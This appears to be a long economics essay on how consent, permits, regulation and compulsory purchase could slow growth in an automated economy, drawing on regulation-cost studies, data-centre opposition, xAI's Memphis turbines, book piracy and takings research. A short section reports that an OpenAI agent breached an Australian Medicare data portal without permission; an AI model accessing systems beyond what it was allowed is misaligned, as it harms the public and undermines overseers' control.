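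In Jones's own model, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so more people work on each one. The calculations above leave out this shift because they hold everything else constant. If workers start out spread evenly over all tasks and then move to the last 5%, the limit rises from 3.6-fold to about 72-fold.

Binder's reply mostly works for officials, because a redundant accountant can retrain as a planning officer or a safety inspector. If 1% of workers now handle permits, moving every worker into that job would allow 100 times as many decisions, enough for nearly eight years of growth at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year.

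But the accountant can't agree to sell her neighbour's house or vote in another town. Only the person concerned can give consent, so only that person's time counts. Someone who spends an hour a week on local proposals could spend 40 after losing their job, enough to keep up with about six years of growth if the number of proposals rose with output. Few people would want to review planning applications full time, though, and having more time to read them may not change the view of a town that dislikes data centres.

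Still, laws rather than engineering determine how many consents a factory needs, and people could agree to general terms in advance or let an AI agent answer for them. The weak-links limit on consent therefore applies only while every project needs a new human decision.

### When people say no

When an owner refuses, the loss to the economy is the extra cost of the next-best option. If a firm needs one site for a factory and 99 in every 100 owners refuse to sell, it can still build on the hundredth site. But if it needs an unbroken power line across 300 parcels, every owner must agree. If each has a 1% chance of refusing and they decide independently, the chance that all 300 agree is about 5%. A right to refuse therefore does far more harm to power lines than to factories, unless the line can go around the owners who refuse or the state can use compulsory purchase.

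Owners who kept miners away from the best deposits would slow growth only slightly. Miners would have to use worse ores, and in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, worsening ores double or triple the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc but lower growth by only about 0.02 a year. Most materials also have substitutes. If copper became too expensive, aluminium could replace it in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and motors and transformers made with aluminium would be about 1.3 times larger.

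When nothing can replace an input, its price is a poor guide to the damage from losing it. Jones's weak links include the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for chip factories. If ASML's neighbours refused to let it expand, they could delay the production of advanced chips everywhere.

Readers of Binder's first part debated whether chips would limit growth. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and the chip industry could start expanding early. But chips could still limit growth if somebody forbids that expansion, because a small part can be essential, as when a failed seal led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up. This is a better argument than Binder's, because older chips can substitute for newer ones.

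Switching sites doesn't help if every owner refuses. That could happen even with a hundred owners if refusals cluster, as they did in the November 2026 votes on data centres.

### Which constraint slows growth most?

Refusal of something irreplaceable reduces output the most, followed by approval caps, delay and payment. Refusal reduces output least where good substitutes exist. The table compares these constraints in an economy that would otherwise grow at 0.59 a year, with output in the unconstrained economy set at 100 each year. The assumptions are illustrative, and a tighter cap or a bigger payment would change the figures a lot.

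| Constraint | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, with substitutes that make capital 2% dearer | 89 | 79 |
| Owners receive and consume 5% of output | 74 | 55 |
| Growth starts 18 months late | 41 | 41 |
| Every structure stands idle for an extra 18 months | 20 | 4 |
| Approvals capped at ten times the initial need | 13 | 0.08 |
| Refusal of something the whole economy needs | 0.3 | under 0.001 |

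Over a shorter period, idle buildings slow growth more than the cap in the table does. Their effect begins at the start, whereas the cap has no effect for almost four years and overtakes idle buildings only in the ninth. A government that replaced project-by-project approval with standing permissions before the cap took effect would avoid the resulting slowdown altogether.

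## What have permits and regulation cost in practice?

Estimates of what rules have cost the American economy range from about 1% of GDP to more than two-thirds of it. They come from an economy that grows by 2 or 3% a year, so they don't directly measure how much permits would slow machines that make machines. But they give some idea of the size of real delays and extra costs, which the calculations so far have assumed.

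The largest estimate comes from Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*. They measured regulation by counting the pages of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, which grew from about 19,000 pages in 1949 to about 134,000 in 2005. They then examined how output, productivity, capital and labour moved as the page count changed. They concluded that the added rules had lowered growth by about two percentage points a year, which over six decades left American GDP at $15.1 trillion at the end of 2011 instead of $53.9 trillion.

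That estimate is hard to believe. It implies output of about $173,000 per person, more than three times the level in Hong Kong, which had some of the lightest regulation of any rich economy. American output per person also grew at roughly the same rate, 2% a year, before and after 1949, though there were far fewer federal rules before then. If new rules cut growth by two percentage points a year, something else must have added about two points over the same decades, and nobody has identified it.

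The method could easily produce too high an estimate. It counts a page that repeals a ban the same as a page that imposes one. The page count also rose through most of the period, while growth slowed in the 1970s for other reasons, including the oil shocks and the end of the post-war boom. The effect of regulation is very hard to separate from these other causes with data from only one country.

Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey instead measured regulation by the budgets of federal regulatory agencies. They found no evidence that bigger budgets slow the growth of GDP or jobs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (2013). This isn't strong evidence that rules are harmless, because an agency with a small budget can enforce a rule that is expensive to follow. Sinclair and Vesey also acknowledge that another team got very different results from similar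 data and methods.

At the low end, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured what firms pay their own staff to comply with rules. They estimated how much of each occupation's work is compliance, then added up the wages using data on the occupations at individual workplaces. From 2002 to 2014, the average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance. The total for 2014 was $239 billion, or about 1.4% of GDP.

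This figure leaves out outside lawyers and accountants, but Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which such advisers account for only about 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing. It also leaves out everything that firms never built or invented because of a rule, which is a more serious omission. The loss that Dawson and Seater estimate is about fifty times as large, and these lost projects would have to explain nearly all of the difference. The true cost to GDP is probably above 1.4%, but there is no good reason to think it is close to fifty times that.

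### Housing and highways

Studies of a single kind of rule can be more precise about how it causes harm, though they aren't always more reliable. For several years the best-known example was *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019). It argued that cities such as New York and San Francisco make workers unusually productive but restrict new housing, so people who would produce more there can't afford to move. Using a model of 220 metropolitan areas, Hsieh and Moretti estimated that these limits had lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009.

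The estimate has not held up well. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan noticed large miscalculations in the paper, which both authors confirmed, according to Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. A later comment in the same journal, Greaney's *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2026), was more damaging. The original paper claimed that looser land-use rules in three productive cities would raise GDP by 3.7%. When Greaney tried to replicate this result, looser rules lowered output, and he traced the discrepancy to errors in the code. He also found that the answer depended on the unit used to count people, which should make no difference. After he fixed that, looser rules raised output, but by about a hundredth as much as the original paper claimed.

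Hsieh disputes the critique, and Bet On It has published his negative referee report on it. A simple calculation suggests that a gain of a few hundredths of 1% might be too small. If one worker in ten moved to a city where they produced 20% more, output would rise by 2%. But the calculation assumes how many people would move and how much more they would produce, and both are in dispute.

Even a correct estimate would have little bearing on an automated economy, because robots don't need housing in San Francisco and a factory run by machines gains less from being near skilled workers.

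Roads are a closer comparison, because an automated economy would spend about a fifth of its output on construction. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2023) collected data on states' spending to build the interstate highways. In *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, they estimate that a new mile cost about $8.75 million from 1956 to 1969 and about $25 million in the 1980s, both in 2016 dollars. Wages and materials prices barely rose over that time. Brooks and Liscow still find the increase after adjusting for geographic differences that affect costs, so builders leaving the hardest routes until last does not fully explain it.

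Brooks and Liscow think part of the explanation is "citizen voice", the growing power of ordinary people to influence government decisions. From around 1970, residents gained environmental reviews and new grounds to sue, which they could use to demand noise barriers, detours or tunnels. But the evidence is only suggestive. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of the increase, perhaps because richer people demand quieter roads, or because land costs more. In *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe find that the price of a new lane mile kept rising, more than doubling between 1984 and 2008, although spending per mile driven fell by 10%.

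If consent made all structures this much more expensive, it would slow an automated economy about as much as a long permit delay. A rough calculation based on Binder's lag table suggests that tripling the cost of structures would lower growth from 0.70 a year to about 0.4. If consent accounted for half of the increase, costs would double and growth would be about 0.5. These figures assume that the extra spending uses up steel and labour, as noise barriers and tunnels do. Money that went to landowners through higher prices would slow growth much less, because they could reinvest it.

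### What happens when a study counts only costs

A study of highway costs includes the price of a noise barrier but not the benefit to the people behind it, who sleep better. The studies of federal regulation also leave out benefits, and the Clean Air Act, the law at issue in the case against xAI, shows how much that omission can matter.

Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson studied nearly 1.2 million yearly records from American factories between 1972 and 1993. They estimated that air-quality rules lowered the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8%, at a cost of about $21 billion a year. That estimate alone does not show that the law made the country poorer by the same amount.

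Some of the benefit appeared decades later, as higher wages for other people. Adam Isen, Maya Rossin-Slater and Reed Walker compared children born just before and just after the 1970 Act cut pollution in the dirtiest counties, with children in cleaner counties as a comparison group. Cleaner air in the year of birth raised earnings at age 30 by about 1%. They valued the lifetime gain at about $6.5 billion for the children born in each year. This wage gain alone offsets nearly a third of the cost to factories, and the whole gain counts towards GDP.

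The Act's biggest benefit was preventing early deaths, which GDP mostly doesn't count. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Act's benefits from 1970 to 1990 were worth about $22 trillion, mostly from preventing those deaths, against costs of about $0.5 trillion. The agency was assessing a law that it enforces, and the total depends heavily on the value it put on a life. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

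On these figures, a study that counted only factory costs would overstate the loss of GDP by nearly half, and would make the Clean Air Act look harmful when it was almost certainly a large gain. The Act may be among the best rules the United States has, and other rules, such as a height limit that protects somebody's view, have no comparable health benefit. But a growth penalty calculated only from the cost of permits includes the cost of preventing harms that would also have reduced output.

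### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

The data-centre boom offers more direct evidence, because AI firms are trying to build as fast as they can while neighbours try to stop some of the projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted at least 75 American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March (*Q1 2026*, 2026). That is roughly as many as in the whole of 2025, when the affected projects totalled $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports third-quarter figures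 from another firm, Relae.

| Quarter of 2026 | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The third row isn't comparable with the others because Relae leaves out delays. It counted 16 cancelled projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

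The dollar figures overstate what the economy lost. They include the full announced value of each project, even if it was only delayed by a few months. A developer who loses one site may also build the same data centre in another county, and neither tracker subtracts the replacement from its total.

However, the totals can't include projects that nobody proposed because a ban was already in place. More than 300 state bills on data centres appeared in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of passing one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) said governments were increasingly acting before any developer had proposed a project. It linked to New York's announcement of the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. If this continues, the count of blocked projects could fall while the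 cost of the restrictions rises.

Much more data-centre capacity is running late than has been blocked by opponents. Sightline Climate (2026), an energy research firm, estimated in March that 30–50% of the world's data-centre capacity scheduled for 2026 would not be finished by the end of the year. It was tracking about 16 gigawatts due in 2026, of which only 5 were under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that there was no sign of building work on the other 11, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the same estimate to another firm, Currence, but the figures match Sightline's so closely that they probably come from the same data.

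The research firm SemiAnalysis says Sightline's total for planned capacity is wrong by multiples. Even if the total is right, Latitude Media (2026) notes that 16 gigawatts would be nearly triple what firms built in 2025. If half of it were late, the industry would still open about 8 gigawatts, roughly 40% more than in 2025. Part of the shortfall may also consist of projects that were never going to happen.

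### How much of the delay comes from rules?

None of these firms breaks the delay down by cause. Sightline lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition together, and Patrizio adds a shortage of skilled construction workers. Any exact figure for how much of the delay comes from law and consent, rather than from power, equipment and labour, would be a guess.

The delay caused by permits would be hard to calculate even with good data, because the waits overlap. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* puts the wait for a large power transformer at 128 to 144 weeks and for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, at 45 to 80 weeks. It also estimates that the construction industry is short 439,000 workers. If a developer orders a transformer and applies for a one-year permit on the same day, the permit adds no delay, because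 the site can't open until the transformer arrives about two and a half years later. If transformers were available in six months, the same permit would delay the project by half a year.

Power is the hardest cause of delay to classify. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 opened nearly five years after requesting a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008. Part of that wait is for the grid operator to check that the new plant won't overload existing lines, and part is due to a shortage of lines, which wait years for permits. A data centre waiting for electricity may therefore be waiting for a permit that somebody else needs. SemiAnalysis reports that a site for the software company Oracle has slipped to 2029 because it has no gas pipeline and faces burdensome regulation as a result.

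Law and consent probably directly explain less than half of the delay to projects due in 2026. Transformers take longer to arrive than many permits, and Construction Owners' *Data Center Projects Face Rising Delays* (2026) still describes access to power as one of the most significant barriers. The share would be higher if it included the permits behind the shortage of power lines, and it is probably rising. Vincent (2026), reporting in *CBRE* on the first half of 2026, adds local approvals to power and fibre as constraints on where firms can build.

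In an automated economy, robots could relieve shortages of transformers and electricians by making more transformers and doing the electricians' work, but people would still have to vote in county referendums. A permit that adds no delay today because the equipment is late anyway could then become the main delay.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI is the clearest case of a firm that didn't wait when it built Colossus, its first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says it was told the project would take 24 months and finished it in 122 days. In HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says a supercomputer of that size would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working.

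The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time. According to gentic.news, xAI paid $35 million for a new substation, which took 97 days to build instead of the typical two and a half years. Meanwhile it ran the site on gas turbines without air permits. In August 2024, the county health department said temporary turbines didn't need permits (The Daily Memphian, 2024). Officials later cited an exemption for turbines that stay for up to 364 days. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, said that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025).

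The number of turbines had grown to nearly 20 by August 2024, according to a letter from the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), which described the smaller ones as the county's ninth-largest source of nitrogen oxides. The group's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, covers the later events. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April, aerial photographs showed 35 on the site. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken days later showed more than 30 giving off heat. After the NAACP threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines it had no permit for, and the county approved the remaining 15 in July. A local board later dismissed the NAACP's appeal as moot.

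By then xAI was moving its power supply across the state line. In July 2025 an affiliate bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed the 27 turbines named in the NAACP's lawsuit. In January 2026 the EPA restated that even portable turbines need permits. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March, three weeks after a hearing where nobody spoke in favour.

xAI gained much less time by not waiting for air permits than the 20 months between 24 months and 122 days. Most of that difference came from fast construction, an existing factory building and money for a substation, all of which a law-abiding firm could have used. The Memphis permit took about six months from application to approval. If xAI had applied when it announced the project in June 2024, it could have had the permit around the end of that year. The turbines were already burning gas by early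 August, so skipping the permit probably saved four or five months. In Southaven the permit took eight weeks, which suggests a saving of about a month for the first turbines. But the law center calls that approval absurdly quick, and the Clean Air Act allows regulators up to a year for a large new source of pollution. A full year's review would have delayed the first turbines by about 11 months.

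The harm fell on the neighbours. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* places Colossus next to historically Black neighbourhoods in South Memphis, and the NAACP complaint describes tens of thousands of people living, studying and working around the Southaven plant. A health study released by the law center estimated that more than 40 turbines at Southaven would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Live in the Future's *xAI Ran 35 Unpermitted Gas Turbines to Train Grok* gives a figure of $30–44 million a year, but for Memphis rather than Southaven. These numbers come from xAI's opponents, but they aren't large for a project of this size. Duke University estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre earns $29 million a day. If xAI's data centres earn close to that rate, the 495 megawatts from the Southaven turbines could support about $14 million of revenue a day, and two or three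 days' revenue would cover a year of the estimated damage.

This suggests that a few months of early operation may have been worth more in output than the harm it caused, so waiting for the permit would have slowed growth. It also suggests that xAI could have afforded better pollution controls, or paid the neighbours, and still opened quickly. Memphis eventually set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its sites, but the city council decided that more than a year after the first turbines arrived.

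More than a year after xAI began installing the Southaven turbines, the court was still deciding whether the NAACP's lawsuit could continue. On 19 October 2026 a federal judge refused to let the Justice Department end the case. According to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), the judge found no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act that gave the government this veto. Later that month, as Stan reports, the judge also rejected xAI's argument that citizens' lawsuits under the Act are unconstitutional, which let the case continue. A firm that builds before a legal dispute is settled can therefore keep most of the time it gained, even if it eventually loses.

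### Pirated books

AI firms also need text to train their models, and much of the best text is copyrighted. Between 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Authors sued, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

According to Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the settlement cost slightly more than the company took in over three months. A year later, its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, enough to cover the settlement in about eight days. If the pirated books brought that growth forward by even a few weeks, the piracy may have paid for itself. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they did, because it also trained its models on much other text.

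Anthropic had a lawful alternative that didn't require the authors' agreement. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could buy printed books, scan them and train models on them without a licence, but that it had no right to build a library from pirated copies. At $20 each, one copy of each of the 500,000 works would have cost $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement. Early in its book-search project, Google scanned around two million books a year. At that pace, scanning 500,000 books would take about three months, and scanning seven million would take more than three years. Anthropic started buying and scanning books in bulk in 2024, about three years after its first pirated downloads.

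Licences would have taken much longer. Judge Alsup's ruling quotes the company's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and Google's experience suggests that it was right to expect one. Authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 over its scanning. The parties took until 2008 to agree on terms that would have covered millions of books, and in 2011 a judge rejected the agreement. Waiting six years would be a huge setback for an AI company. So the growth penalty from respecting authors' property depends mainly on what they legally own. If they can refuse to let anyone train on their books, the delay could be years, but if they can only insist that a firm buys a copy, respecting their property takes months and a modest sum of money.

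### The Medicare portal

A firm that acts without permission can also prompt new rules for itself and its competitors. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI, and that the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

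The cost of that reaction depends on rules that Australia has yet to write, so nobody can estimate it, but it could easily exceed the direct damage. If the government made every AI agent wait for approval before using a public system, the delay would affect all firms operating in Australia, including those whose agents had never entered a system without permission.

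## Do economies grow faster when governments can take property?

An owner who refuses to sell can stop a project for good unless the state can force a sale. If economies grow faster when governments have that power, AI that always waited for the owner's agreement would slow growth. But if the power discourages investment, an economy that respects property might grow faster. Economic theory supports both predictions, and it also implies that owners who are sure of compensation will build too much.

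### Should the farmer build a barn?

The usual argument for secure property is that people invest less when the state might take what they build. Suppose a farmer can spend $100,000 on a barn that will be worth $110,000 to her if she keeps her land, and there is a one-in-five chance that the state will take it. If the state pays nothing, the barn is worth $88,000 to her on average, so she doesn't build it.

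If the state pays the barn's full value, she gets $110,000 whether or not it takes the land, so she builds. But if the state would knock the barn down to make way for a road, the barn is worth only $88,000 to society on average, and the promise of compensation has led her to waste $12,000. Chen and Yeh (2014) describe such owners in *Growth Under the Shadow of Expropriation?* as over-insured, because they pay no premium for their cover.

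Whether an owner should build a barn on land the state might take depends on whether the state would use the barn or demolish it. If the state would use it, the barn keeps its value after the land is taken, so it is wasteful not to build. Paying owners nothing therefore discourages wasteful building where the state would clear the land for a road, but it discourages useful investment where the government would take over a factory and run it.

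In their 2016 draft, Chen and Yeh put the owner's decision into a formula. She invests an amount *I*, which gives her property a value of *V*(*I*). The state takes it with probability π and pays compensation of *C*(*I*). She keeps investing until

*V*′(*I*) = (1 − π*C*′(*I*)) / (1 − π)

Here *V*′ is the value her last dollar of investment adds, and *C*′ is the compensation it adds. If compensation doesn't rise with investment, *C*′ is zero, and with a one-in-five risk of a taking she stops investing once an extra dollar adds less than $1.25 of value. If compensation always equals value, she invests until an extra dollar adds exactly a dollar of value, however likely a taking is.

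If owners receive full value, the risk of a taking shouldn't change how much they invest, and any effect on growth must come from what the government does with the land. Compulsory purchase lets governments acquire land even when owners refuse to sell. In Chen and Yeh's model, the public works that follow raise growth where public works are scarce and lower it where there are already too many. They also cite studies showing that American governments often pay less than market value, especially for cheap land. Such underpayment would discourage investment. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether the power to take land speeds up growth.

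### Judges chosen at random

The effect is hard to measure because governments choose where to take land. They often clear declining neighbourhoods, which makes takings look harmful, but they also build in places they expect to boom, which makes takings look beneficial.

Chen and Yeh got around this problem by studying the 12 regional federal appeals courts in the United States, called circuits. A circuit's rulings bind only the lower federal courts in its own region. State statutes and legal treatises cite a circuit's rulings on land about ten times as often inside the circuit as outside it, which suggests that state governments pay attention to them too.

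Three randomly chosen judges hear each case. Chen and Yeh found that Democratic appointees from racial minorities were 20 percentage points more likely than other judges to side with the owner, while Republican appointees who had worked as federal prosecutors were 18 points more likely to side with the government. When the random draw puts one of these judges on a panel, the law in that region may shift for reasons unrelated to its economy.

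The study covers 134 rulings between 1975 and 2008 on *physical takings*, in which a government occupies or damages land, for example by building a dam that floods it. In the four years after a ruling for the government, GDP grew 1.1 percentage points a year faster than after a ruling for the owner. House-price growth was 1.2 points higher. Growth did not differ significantly in the years before the rulings, as we would expect if chance decided who heard the cases. Leaving out any one circuit barely changed the results.

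On federally funded transport projects, governments also took land from businesses 12% more often and from homes 7% less often, and they built more highways. This suggests that some of the growth came from projects that owners could otherwise have blocked.

Employment rose overall, but racial minorities' chance of having a job fell by about 2 percentage points relative to white people's. The effects on displacement, public housing and poverty were each less than 1 percentage point. Chen and Yeh mention Poletown, a Detroit neighbourhood that the city took for a General Motors factory. The factory employed fewer people than the businesses it had displaced.

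### Is the effect too big to believe?

An extra 1.1 points of growth a year for four years would raise a region's GDP by about 4.5%. The American economy now produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the gain for an average circuit would be about $110 billion a year. By comparison, Chen and Yeh cite an estimate that the whole country spends about $95 billion a year on policies to help particular places. A single court ruling on land seems unlikely to have so large an effect.

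The same draft also compares rulings for the government with no ruling at all, which gives a more plausible answer. Those rulings raised growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, or 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP after four years. If both results are right, most of the larger gap comes from slower growth after owners win. That is possible because governments win about two-thirds of these cases, and a defeat may therefore change their plans more than a victory does.

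The study also rests on less evidence than 134 rulings might suggest. Circuits had no ruling on a physical taking in about three-quarters of the years studied. The two groups of judges whose votes were predictable filled only about 40 of the roughly 400 panel seats, so the estimates depend on how chance assigned those few seats.

The industry results are also hard to reconcile with the total. After rulings for the government, annual growth rose by 3.9 points in construction, 1.4 in transport and utilities, and 5.7 in agriculture, but fell by 9.2 points in services. If services were about a sixth of the economy, that fall alone would cut GDP growth by 1.5 points, and the gains Chen and Yeh report in other industries would add back only about 1 point. GDP growth should then have fallen, unless manufacturing and the few remaining industries grew much faster than usual.

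Chen and Yeh wrote their first draft in January 2010, and the study is still a working paper sixteen years later, a long time even in economics, where reviews are slow. *Expropriation, Inequality, and Growth* (Chen and Yeh 2012) estimated that growth rose by 0.2 points. This is close to their later comparison with no ruling, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Chen and Yeh (2023) posted the study again under the title they had used in 2014. The leading journal *Econometrica* published a statistical paper in 2012, coauthored by Chen, that used the effect of these rulings as its worked example. So the basic design has had serious scrutiny, though this doesn't extend to the full set of results.

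Compulsory purchase probably helps growth a little in the United States, and the smaller figure is the better estimate of how much. But that figure measures only the effect of a court widening or narrowing the power. A country with no compulsory purchase at all could lose much more to holdouts.

### What happened after *Kelo*?

In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let New London, Connecticut, take private homes for a development plan that was supposed to create more than 1,000 jobs. Levine-Schnur and Wagner, in *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact* (2025), cite surveys in which 80–90% of respondents disagreed with the ruling. All but five states then reformed their laws on compulsory purchase, mostly to limit takings for private development. If such takings were important for growth, the states that restricted them should have grown more slowly afterwards.

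Several studies looked for economic harm from state limits on eminent domain and found none. The Institute for Justice's *Doomsday?* compared construction jobs, building permits and property-tax revenue before and after the reforms, and between states with stronger and weaker reforms. Carpenter and Ross (2010), in *Do Restrictions on Eminent Domain Harm Economic Development?*, reached the same conclusion in an academic journal. Both worked at the Institute for Justice, which had represented the homeowner Susette Kelo in court and campaigned for the reforms. But Byrne (2017), in *Have Post-Kelo Restrictions on Eminent Domain Influenced State Economic Development?*, also found no harm to employment or state output, or to incomes in densely populated counties.

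These findings are weaker than they look, partly because 14 of the first 37 new laws gave owners little protection against takings for development. Levine-Schnur and Wagner also cite research showing that the states that passed strong laws already tended to have more valuable new housing and less inequality. If those states were already on course to do well, the laws could have slowed their growth without making them fall behind the others.

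The effect may also have been too small to detect. New York City started only six or seven projects a year that involved compulsory purchase, including those for roads and schools. If takings for private development added 0.1% to a state's GDP, the increase would almost certainly not show up in a comparison of whole states.

Levine-Schnur and Wagner looked more closely, at individual plots of land in New York. They compared redevelopment sites with plots 200 to 400 metres away, and also tested for effects up to 800 metres from the projects. Neither jobs nor businesses increased detectably, and both fell slightly on the redeveloped sites. This is better evidence that such takings often fail to deliver the jobs politicians promise. It isn't conclusive, because some projects were for housing, which can be valuable without employing many people.

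After *Kelo*, the city also became 90% less likely to take property for economic development, although New York State never restricted such takings. Levine-Schnur and Wagner think officials were responding to public opinion, but they concede that the city may have run out of suitable projects. If they are right about public opinion, consent can limit what a government does even where the law doesn't require it.

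Kerekes and Stansel (2016), in *Takings and Tax Revenue*, found no evidence that states with more takings for development collected more tax, and some evidence that their revenue later grew more slowly. It is unclear whether the takings caused the slower growth, since states with weak economies may take more property to attract developers.

Compulsory purchase can waste land. In 2022, North Carolina promised $450 million to the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast and used compulsory purchase to clear dozens of homes and a church for its factory. VinFast prepared the site but never opened the plant, and the state is now suing it for $80 million, according to the Independent Institute's *Kelo's Legacy* (2026). In Freeport, Texas, the authorities set out to take a historic neighbourhood before they had any specific plan for it. The Independent Institute opposes takings of this kind and chose bad examples.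 But both cases show that when the state clears a site for a firm, the firm can walk away and leave much of the loss with taxpayers and former owners, whereas a firm that has to buy the land itself risks its own money on the project.

Strict limits on taking property may be worth more over time than they first seem. In *The Long-Term Impact of Kelo v. City of New London*, Lopez, Pace and Murphy (2025) compare Michigan, which passed strong reforms, with North Carolina, which passed mild ones. They argue that developers and officials find more loopholes as public attention fades, so a power to take property that looks efficient at first can become wasteful later.

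This is consistent with Chen and Yeh, because the laws passed after *Kelo* mostly restricted takings for private development. Governments could still take land for roads, pipelines and power lines. Holdouts do the most harm to networks like these, so compulsory purchase should add much more to growth when it is used for them than when it is used for factories. Data centres resemble the car factory, so growth would probably slow little if AI firms had no power to take sites for them, provided that utilities could still take land for the transmission lines.

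### Clearing slums and enclosing commons

Two older programmes took land on a much larger scale. Between 1949 and 1974, the American government gave cities money to buy up and clear run-down areas, often by compulsory purchase. Cities could take part only after their state had passed an enabling law, and states did this at different times. William Collins and Katharine Shester used those differences in timing to estimate the programme's effects in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States* (2013). They found that an extra $100 of federal grants per resident raised a city's median income in 1980 by about 2.6% and its median property value by about 7.7%. Chen and Yeh instead summarise the result as a 4% rise in property values from five more years with an enabling law.

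These gains are much bigger than any the studies of *Kelo* found. One reason may be that the cities started with worse housing, so clearing it did more good. Another is that the land came with a large federal subsidy, so taxpayers elsewhere bore part of the cost. Collins and Shester estimate the effect of the whole programme, including the subsidy, so we can't tell from their results how much a city would have gained from the power to take land without the subsidy.

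City averages also don't show what happened to the people who had to leave. Urban renewal displaced hundreds of thousands of families and tens of thousands of businesses. Collins and Shester found that the gains weren't explained by changes in the make-up of the population, such as poorer residents leaving, but a family can be worse off even when its city's median income rises.

English enclosure is an even larger example. For centuries, many villages farmed scattered strips of land in open fields and shared their pasture, so one farmer couldn't easily change crops or drain a field without the others' agreement. Between about 1750 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts that replaced these arrangements, parish by parish, with separate private farms. An act usually needed the support of the people who owned most of the land, and then bound everyone else. The acts overcame holdouts, and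 they also created property rights more secure than the old ones.

Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer studied all of these acts in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2022). Because richer or more ambitious parishes might have enclosed sooner, the researchers estimated the effect of enclosure using quirks of the parliamentary process that affected whether a parish's act passed. Enclosure led to significantly higher crop yields and more unequal landholding.

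Most owners received land in return for what they gave up. But many cottagers had grazed a cow or gathered fuel on the common by custom, without a legal right to it, and they often got nothing. A small owner might receive a plot and then have to sell it because he couldn't afford the fences and legal fees. If a parish produced more after enclosure, the owners could have compensated the cottagers out of the increase and still gained, so the higher yields don't prove that the losers had to go unpaid.

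### When property isn't safe

The evidence so far comes mainly from places where owners could expect some payment and a hearing in court. The best-known study of countries without those protections is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. It compares 64 former colonies, using a risk-rating firm's scores for how safe private investment was from government seizure between 1985 and 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10 (safest).

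Rich countries might protect property because they can afford good courts, so comparing rich and poor countries would not show which causes which. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson therefore looked for something that had shaped a country's institutions long ago but had no other effect on its income today, and chose the death rates of early European settlers. They argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they survived, and demanded protection for their property. In places where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonial powers set up governments to extract wealth, and those institutions persisted after colonial rule ended.

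On a 10-point scale of how safe property is from government seizure, Nigeria scored about 5.6 and Chile about 7.8. "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" estimates that a difference of that size would make a country about seven times richer in the long run.

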